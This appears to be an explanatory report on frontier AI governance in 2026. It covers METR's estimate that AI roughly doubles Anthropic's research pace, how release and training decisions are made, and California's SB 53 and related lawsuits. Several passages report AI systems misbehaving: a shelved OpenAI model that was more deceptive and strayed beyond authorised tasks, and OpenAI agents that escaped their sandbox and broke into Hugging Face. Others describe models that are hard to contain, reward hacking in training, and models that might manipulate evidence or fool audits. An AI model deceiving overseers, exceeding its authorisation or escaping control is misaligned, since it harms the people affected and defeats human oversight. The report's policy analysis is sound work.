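By the time of the August Risk Report, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2", and rated the overall risk as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, observed that Anthropic was less confident in that rating than before because its best tests had become too easy. It is unclear whether "low" was an increase, because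 Anthropic had used both "low" and "very low" for this risk in February.

METR had also read the private version, where Anthropic was less sure. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that, on one of Anthropic's leading indicators, progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

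METR's complaint is fair. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and the public version left out the possibility that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. Anthropic concluded that it hadn't because it believed its estimate erred on the high side. But when Anthropic can't be sure whether a model is above its threshold for known biological weapons, it treats the model as above it. It did the opposite here, even though the call was closer.

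The system card for Opus 5.5 followed on September 22. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic estimated in the card that research was going at least 1.5 times as fast. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This estimate is weak support for saying that the threshold was not met, because it gives a lower limit, and showing that the speedup is below two requires an upper limit. Mowshowitz also mentions an estimate of about 1.7 in the card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models.

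### What METR found in November

METR published two documents on November 5, one of them a review of the August report's section on automated research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The two judgements are compatible because research can speed up well before it produces a model that could cause a catastrophe.

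The other document was the assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR staff had spent eleven weeks with internal data for it. They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team held this view. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

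The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

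Mowshowitz points out that, from the public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, when the first Mythos model arrived, and otherwise rose at the old rate. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that hard to maintain. However, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. In that case, progress has accelerated, but by less than a factor of two.

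METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Models were not yet making highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, but staff described "signs of life".

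### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that confidential details could help other AI developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the redacted material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow research down. In May METR asked Anthropic to report on the efficiency of its algorithms. By November METR had seen such figures but could not publish them.

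Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If the company has found ways to make AI research much faster, explaining them would help its rivals do the same, which could increase the danger the threshold is meant to give warning of. Anthropic would also lose a commercial advantage, so its safety argument and its commercial interests both favor redaction, and an outsider can't tell how much each contributed to the decision. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

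The redactions cover the points a reader would most want to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. That bears on the second condition, that the trend seems likely to lead to more acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can examine the benchmark scores, but METR has implied that they are not its best evidence.

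METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR's second disclosure was that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on it.

### Why the estimate can't settle the question

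Anthropic makes about 16 months of progress in a year at 1.3 times the old rate, and 36 months at three times the old rate. The 24-month threshold is well inside that range.

METR did not attach a probability to its range of 1.3 to 3. If, for illustration, there is a 90% chance that the true figure lies in that range, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the figure is above the threshold of two is about 48%. With uncertainty this wide, Anthropic could be 95% confident that the figure was below two only if its central estimate were about 1.3 or lower, and 95% confident that it was above two only if the estimate were about 3 or higher. The confidence interval for the benchmark scores, 1.5 to 2.8, is narrower but also includes two.

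The answer also depends on the baseline. METR measured the average rate between March 2024 and October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI, and the two may differ. Summaries of METR's work have used other periods. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, compares the present with "a year ago".

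dprkay gives the recent trend on METR's chart as 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was about 15.3 points a year. The table shows how much the result depends on that number. The first and last rows are invented.

| Baseline | Points a year | Recent rate divided by baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AI was already adding 10% to progress in the earlier period, so the rate without it was lower | 13.9 | 2.1 |
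| The rate at which the threshold is exactly met | 14.5 | 2.0 |
| Earlier rate implied by METR's main estimate | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| The fastest three model generations were quicker than the average | 18 | 1.6 |

Both adjustments are reasonable. Anthropic's engineers were already using AI to write code in 2025, so METR's baseline probably includes some AI help, and removing it would raise the ratio. But METR warned that Anthropic may have gone through an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later increase look bigger than it was. Changing the baseline by less than one point a year is enough to move the result from 1.9 to 2.

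When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

### "May imminently meet"

In the same week, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. An S-1 is the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, and misleading statements in it can bring legal liability.

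On November 6, the day after METR published its findings, Ajeya Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares METR's findings with the policy's two conditions. METR had found that progress was about twice as fast, and that AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast. Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report.

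Her reading is strongest on the word "expect", because the policy counts an expected doubling, and a company that tells investors it may imminently meet a threshold is close to expecting a doubling. Her reading is weaker on the baseline, since METR did not claim to have measured Anthropic's fastest rate over three generations. "Plausibly crossed", METR's phrase for the July models, seems to describe the public evidence better than "crossed".

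Cotra also estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms alone would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she arrived at about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

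In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra found the match surprisingly good, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Such reports warrant caution. When Anthropic's staff reported becoming four times as productive with an earlier Mythos model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that the real effect was like having everyone work four hours for every one, including time spent thinking and in meetings as well as coding.

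Other critics have questioned how much of the acceleration AI caused. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is below two, but it does not put Anthropic below the threshold, because under the policy the doubling must be substantially, but not necessarily entirely, due to AI. The figure still surprised them. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4%.

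Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a stronger objection. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli looks at that used for experiments. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more computers to test them on. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and experimental computing power both triple, progress triples too, but 45% of the credit goes to the extra computers. Taking this into account, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

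Whether that would matter under the policy depends on what "substantially" means, which Anthropic does not define. A 40% share could easily qualify. Anthropic lists computing power among the other factors, which favours Tadepalli's accounting. But if Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers faster, automation is still part of the cause.

McCandlish replied on X to METR's report. According to Brinsa, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but it was "hard to say exactly how much". His reply is consistent with both the filing and Cotra's reading.

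### What crossing the threshold requires

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to withhold a model or to pause development, as OpenAI must at its Critical level. Instead, Anthropic lists five things it will do:

- complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with the published constitution for its models
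- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by studying their internal workings and by testing whether its own auditing methods can be fooled
- get its internal testers to the point where they find jailbreaks better than all the participants in its established bounty programmes combined
- report on all of this in its Risk Reports, and have at least one expert and disinterested outside party review them

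Some of these would be expensive, and the second would make it much harder for a model or an employee to tamper with a training run unnoticed. But Anthropic describes its plans more fully in a separate roadmap, and it calls the goals there public targets rather than hard commitments. The requirement for outside review is easier to check, and METR's reviews of the August report suggest that Anthropic was already doing much of what it requires before deciding whether it applied.

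Anthropic recommends considerably more for the whole industry. At this threshold, it thinks a developer should make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor a malicious insider, even the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that nobody has trained dangerous goals into the models, on purpose or by accident, and should allow for the possibility that the models have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic commits to staying in line with these standards only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

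## How claims decide whether a model is released

Someone at the company has to weigh the evidence for a claim about how dangerous a model is, then decide whether to release the model to everyone, limit it to chosen users, keep it for staff or abandon it. Companies now make similar decisions earlier, before employees use a model for real work and before training continues.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

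OpenAI's staff prepare a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report for its Safety Advisory Group. The first describes what the model can do. The second covers how the model could cause severe harm, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the residual risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or reject the safeguards and suggest better ones. OpenAI wants any further demands to be as targeted as possible, to avoid disrupting the release more than necessary.

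The group can't block a release. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk, and may do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Once the chief executive approves a release, it goes ahead unless the board reverses the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also demand reports.

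Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decided together whether to release a model. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing it. The trust's members, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, can appoint most of its directors, which gives them indirect power over releases. The trust may also request an outside review of a Risk Report. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, and Mowshowitz recommends that it do so next time. Staff provide another check. For one of its 2026 risk reports, Anthropic let its Stress-Testing Team and its wider technical staff read the text it had redacted from the public version.

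Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework named three that might be involved: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If a model has reached a threshold, the appropriate body must find the safety case adequate before general release. On paper, that body has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, which only makes recommendations. But the framework did not rank the three councils, so an outsider can't tell which would prevail if they disagreed.

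In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) argues that keeping control over AI requires someone who can notice when things are going badly wrong, object, halt the system and undo the damage. That person must also have something to lose by staying silent. OpenAI's advisory group can notice a problem and object, but it can't halt a release. The chief executive can do all four, but also has the strongest commercial reasons to approve a release. McKee wants companies to publicly name the person responsible for every consequential decision.

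### Limited release, internal use and refusal

A company usually releases a model when it can defend an adequacy claim for the public version. GPT-6 Astra was released this way, even though it was above OpenAI's highest cyber threshold. Three cases from 2026 had different outcomes.

Anthropic published the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) on April 7 without making the model generally available. Mythos Preview was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws in important software. No below-threshold claim had failed, because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. In August, Mowshowitz still found it odd that Anthropic left cyber risks out of its core threat models.

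In April, Anthropic lacked an adequacy claim for the general public. A limited release needs an easier claim, that a few known organisations will use the model responsibly and keep their accounts secure. The safeguards don't have to withstand attempts by the general public to bypass them. Nine weeks later, Anthropic had classifiers it considered good enough and released Fable 5 to the public. So the restriction on Mythos Preview worked more like a delay than a refusal, and it gave defenders a head start.

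The second case is Model 2, the unreleased model in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic's staff were already using it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, but the company had no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lack of release plans doesn't mean the model failed a safety test. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic might have specialised the model for internal work, thought it too dangerous to release, or worried that it would speed up rivals.

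Model 2's scores fit the first guess fairly well. It was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, which Mowshowitz estimated to be about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on 449 real research problems from inside Anthropic, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. According to the Chinese news report *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85% on these problems. The report treats the disclosure partly as a message to investors before Anthropic's share listing, since admitting to a stronger model also advertises it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026) points out that Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos to the public in April either.

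GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a safety claim that a company could not make. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but dropped the release, Reuters reported on September 28 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

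For the original Astra, OpenAI's protection against unauthorised actions relied mainly on training the model to respect restrictions. If the model strays outside its authorised tasks, that is direct evidence against this protection, however well its filters stop malicious users. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the refusal applied to one version and delayed the release by perhaps a month or two. It still shows that a failed test can stop a product with a planned release date. How often this happens is unknown, because a company can drop an unannounced model without telling anyone.

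### Claims before training and internal use

A model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it, and a decision made just before release comes too late to prevent that. Thieves can steal the model, and agents can break out of their test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Staff may also give an unreleased model more access than any customer would.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* had already proposed an earlier check in 2024, under which developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. OpenAI's 2025 framework also covers important agents that only its own staff use. Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to some large internal deployments in September 2025, and in the August report, Anthropic included a section on its review before internal deployment.

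On September 28, 2026, the day of the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI went further, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities at each level of capability make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

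A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the process is supposed to work:

1. The training team explains how it will keep the run safe. It has to cover the training itself (for example, how it will find and repair tasks in which the model can cheat its way to a high score), the isolation of the model from other systems, and live monitoring.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
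3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI activates a plan to pause every affected run.

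The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case, and OpenAI considers this when assessing that person's performance. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, and auditors are meant to get enough access to check them.

As written, these rules make it easier to stop a training run at OpenAI than a release, because one senior reviewer can veto training but even the whole Safety Advisory Group can't veto a launch. The dissenting report should also help offset the bias of a safety case's writers towards their own conclusion. But the dissenter and the reviewers are all OpenAI employees, and OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

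In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes what changes at each stage.

| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In sandboxes cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
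| Internal deployment | In staff's everyday work, with access to the internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | In products for individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of suspicious users |

OpenAI gives three reasons for strict controls during research. The models have not finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run them on a much larger scale than customers do, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. And during training, models take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. OpenAI can stop the output of any research job within 35 seconds of an order. McKee asks companies to publish specific, testable details like this one.

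The review before internal deployment may matter most, because afterwards the model can reach the systems that OpenAI uses to build and run its products. OpenAI tests whether the model bypasses security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. It also replays past coding sessions to see how the model would behave in them. When staff then use the model, OpenAI applies the same classifiers for cyber and biological misuse that it will apply to public use, and monitors everything the model does.

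OpenAI acknowledges that, given the current state of research, alignment alone can't be trusted to prevent harm, so it relies on isolation during training. When a model leaves the sandbox, it gains access to valuable systems, and safety depends less on isolation and more on alignment. Monitoring and classifiers partly compensate for the reduced isolation. But the review still has to support a claim about how the model will behave, which is much harder to establish than a claim that a sandbox has no internet connection.

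Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, publishes a system card and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. It also reviews the monitoring alerts from internal use. A slow internal rollout can therefore provide evidence that no laboratory test could, if the company allows enough time for problems to appear.

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that even a perfectly accurate check on deployment would come too late. Thieves could steal the methods for building a dangerous model before anyone had deployed one, and a company that waits until it is close to danger may not be able to stop as quickly as it expected. OpenAI's requirements for training answer part of this objection because they apply earlier, but someone could still steal a training method from a company that has followed them all.

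### The argument from marginal risk

Marginal risk is the extra danger a model's release adds, given everything else that is available. A company may argue that this risk is small because rivals' models can already do the same things.

Suppose that competitors already sell equally capable models with weaker safeguards. If a careful company withholds its own model because it looks only at the total risk, it prevents no attacks, since attackers will use a competitor's model. It also deprives defenders and researchers of a useful tool and sends customers to less careful companies. Anthropic reasoned similarly about the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, which it considered minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws.

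However, every company can use this argument at once. Suppose five companies offer models that an attacker could use equally well, and together these models create a 5% chance of a catastrophe. If one company withdrew its model, the attacker would switch to another and the chance would still be 5%. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, yet the risk would disappear if all five withdrew. The first company to release such a model can't use this argument, but later companies can because of that first release.

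OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, with information to support this. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), a news report from the time, described the clause as a sign of growing pressure to release models quickly.

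The third condition prevents the worst version of the problem, in which companies keep undercutting each other. But every company that followed the rule could still end up just slightly safer than the most careless one. The first condition doesn't prevent this, because in the example above each company would pass it. A company would also have difficulty showing that its safeguards are more protective than another's, since there is no agreed way to compare them.

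Marginal reasoning can affect OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI doesn't invoke this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI must make an announcement only if it lowers the level of protection it requires, so the public may not learn how much a rival's release influenced an ordinary approval.

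Anthropic's August report covers both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk given that other developers exist, and Mowshowitz welcomed the inclusion of both. This is much better than giving the marginal risk alone, because readers can see whether a small addition comes on top of a large danger. The report also discusses the benefits of Anthropic operating at the frontier, which are easy to overstate because the company profits from being there. Anthropic promises to keep to its strictest recommendations only if it can be confident that other relevant developers do too, so what rivals do affects its policy as well as its individual releases.

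Companies could avoid the problem by agreeing on shared limits. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of shared limits on ability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. It wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it did not specify where the limit would be or how a developer would pass the check. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that governments would have to change companies' incentives and help with monitoring. Any such agreement would have to include the least careful developer, because the others could cite its models to justify releasing their own.

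### Deadlines and doubts among staff

Testing takes time that a company could spend selling the model. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with months for earlier ones. In its framework published that month, OpenAI explained that it could now release better models more often and so needed tests that could keep up with the releases. Automated tests suit many small updates, but many of them are now too easy for the models to be informative, so the useful evidence increasingly comes from slower work by experts.

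McKee proposes that companies publish two "clocks", one for how long they take to build a system and one for how long anyone takes to check it. Checking can take longer than building. METR needed eleven weeks working with Anthropic's data to estimate how much AI was speeding up research, while Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 in nine weeks.

Westover doubts that safety cases will stop a dangerous release under such pressure. Nobody yet knows how to argue convincingly that a model is safe if it is capable enough to be dangerous, so reviewers will have to rely on their judgement, which the pressure to continue will influence. He expects companies to carry on as before with a stamp of approval. OpenAI gave up a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, which is evidence against the strongest version of this view. But that model failed visibly, and Westover's argument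 is about a model that passes when it shouldn't.

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The article is not a survey, and the employees may not agree on what "safely" means. But they have seen these models at work, and almost nobody outside the companies has.

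OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Employees were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. This would keep the models away from malicious customers, but it would not protect the company's code, research and training data from a model its staff could not control.

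## What the law requires of published claims

Before 2026, an American AI company that broke its own safety framework risked little more than damage to its reputation. Laws against deceiving customers applied to AI companies, but no law required them to have a framework or publish a system card. That changed in California on January 1, 2026, when the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect.

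Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024. Eight members of Congress had written to him calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) then proposed a "trust but verify" approach, which SB 53 largely follows. Companies still write their own rules, but the state can now fine them for breaking those rules or for misleading people about the danger.

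### What a developer has to publish

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, outside assessment, protection of model weights and risks from internal use. The law doesn't set the thresholds. A developer can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives a reason, which nobody has to approve.

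By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else the developer did to follow its framework. A developer can lawfully report that no outside evaluators were involved. A system card, which companies used to publish by choice, can serve as the transparency report.

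A developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its staff use. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

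### What counts as a misleading statement

SB 53 bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans extend beyond official documents, so a statement in an interview or a blog post could also break the law.

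The definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than it sounds. The risk must be that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
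- evade the control of its developer or user

A cyberattack that a human hacker closely directs therefore seems to fall outside the definition. So does automated AI research, unless it leads to one of the listed events. But if a company's framework covers either subject, the company could still break the law by falsely saying it followed the framework.

The definition also limits the argument from marginal risk. A developer may disregard dangerous information that people can already get elsewhere, but another AI model of this general kind, such as a rival's chatbot, doesn't count as a source.

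A statement doesn't break the ban if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A sincere but unreasonable belief is no defence. This test could be hard to apply. For example, Anthropic reported that nobody in its February staff survey believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one answer was missing. A court would have to decide whether that statement concerned catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, whether the missing answer was material, and whether it was reasonable to count it as a "no".

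The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold for counting as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a valuable model, but a public finding that the company had lied about safety might.

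To enforce the law, the state also has to find out about violations. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 gives new whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but an engineer outside those roles who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

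### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cyberattack capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the misalignment safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework requires at that level. If that is true, OpenAI violated SB 53 as well as its own policy.

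*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework. OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

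Even on OpenAI's reading, its compliance depended on a below-threshold claim, because it had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this and relied on proxies and expert judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best results on benchmarks of autonomous work. When a company makes its safeguards conditional on an ability it can't measure well, its compliance is hard to prove or disprove.

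The good-faith exception might not have helped OpenAI much. It covers misleading statements, but failing to follow a framework is a separate violation with no such exception. An honest misreading could excuse OpenAI for saying it had complied, but not for failing to comply.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the meaning of "comply with" remains untested in court.

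### The suits that followed the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that reportable incidents must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

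Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to bring out that deceptive behaviour, whereas OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or found a way out that nobody was watching.

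California Attorney General Rob Bonta had been building an AI accountability programme since at least February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued the company on November 16. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public-nuisance statute.

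Much of the complaint is about safety claims. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the attack it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The complaint also says OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face, and has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major developer had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

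Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can sue over a business statement that is likely to deceive people, even if the company believed it. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but if a court counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $250 million. The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state sue over breaches of other laws, so a case brought under it can still include arguments based on SB 53.

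In June, Florida's Attorney General also turned to state consumer law, suing OpenAI and Sam Altman and alleging, among other things, that they had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. Private groups can't collect SB 53's penalties, but Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations have asked a California court for orders against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). So far, older consumer laws have led to more public legal action over frontier safety claims than SB 53, which was written for the purpose.

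### The European model report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's rules on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused and must show another way that it meets the same legal duties.

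The code comes much closer than SB 53 to requiring a safety case. Before putting a model on the European market, a developer that has signed the code must normally give the EU's AI Office a model report. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how the company decided to proceed.

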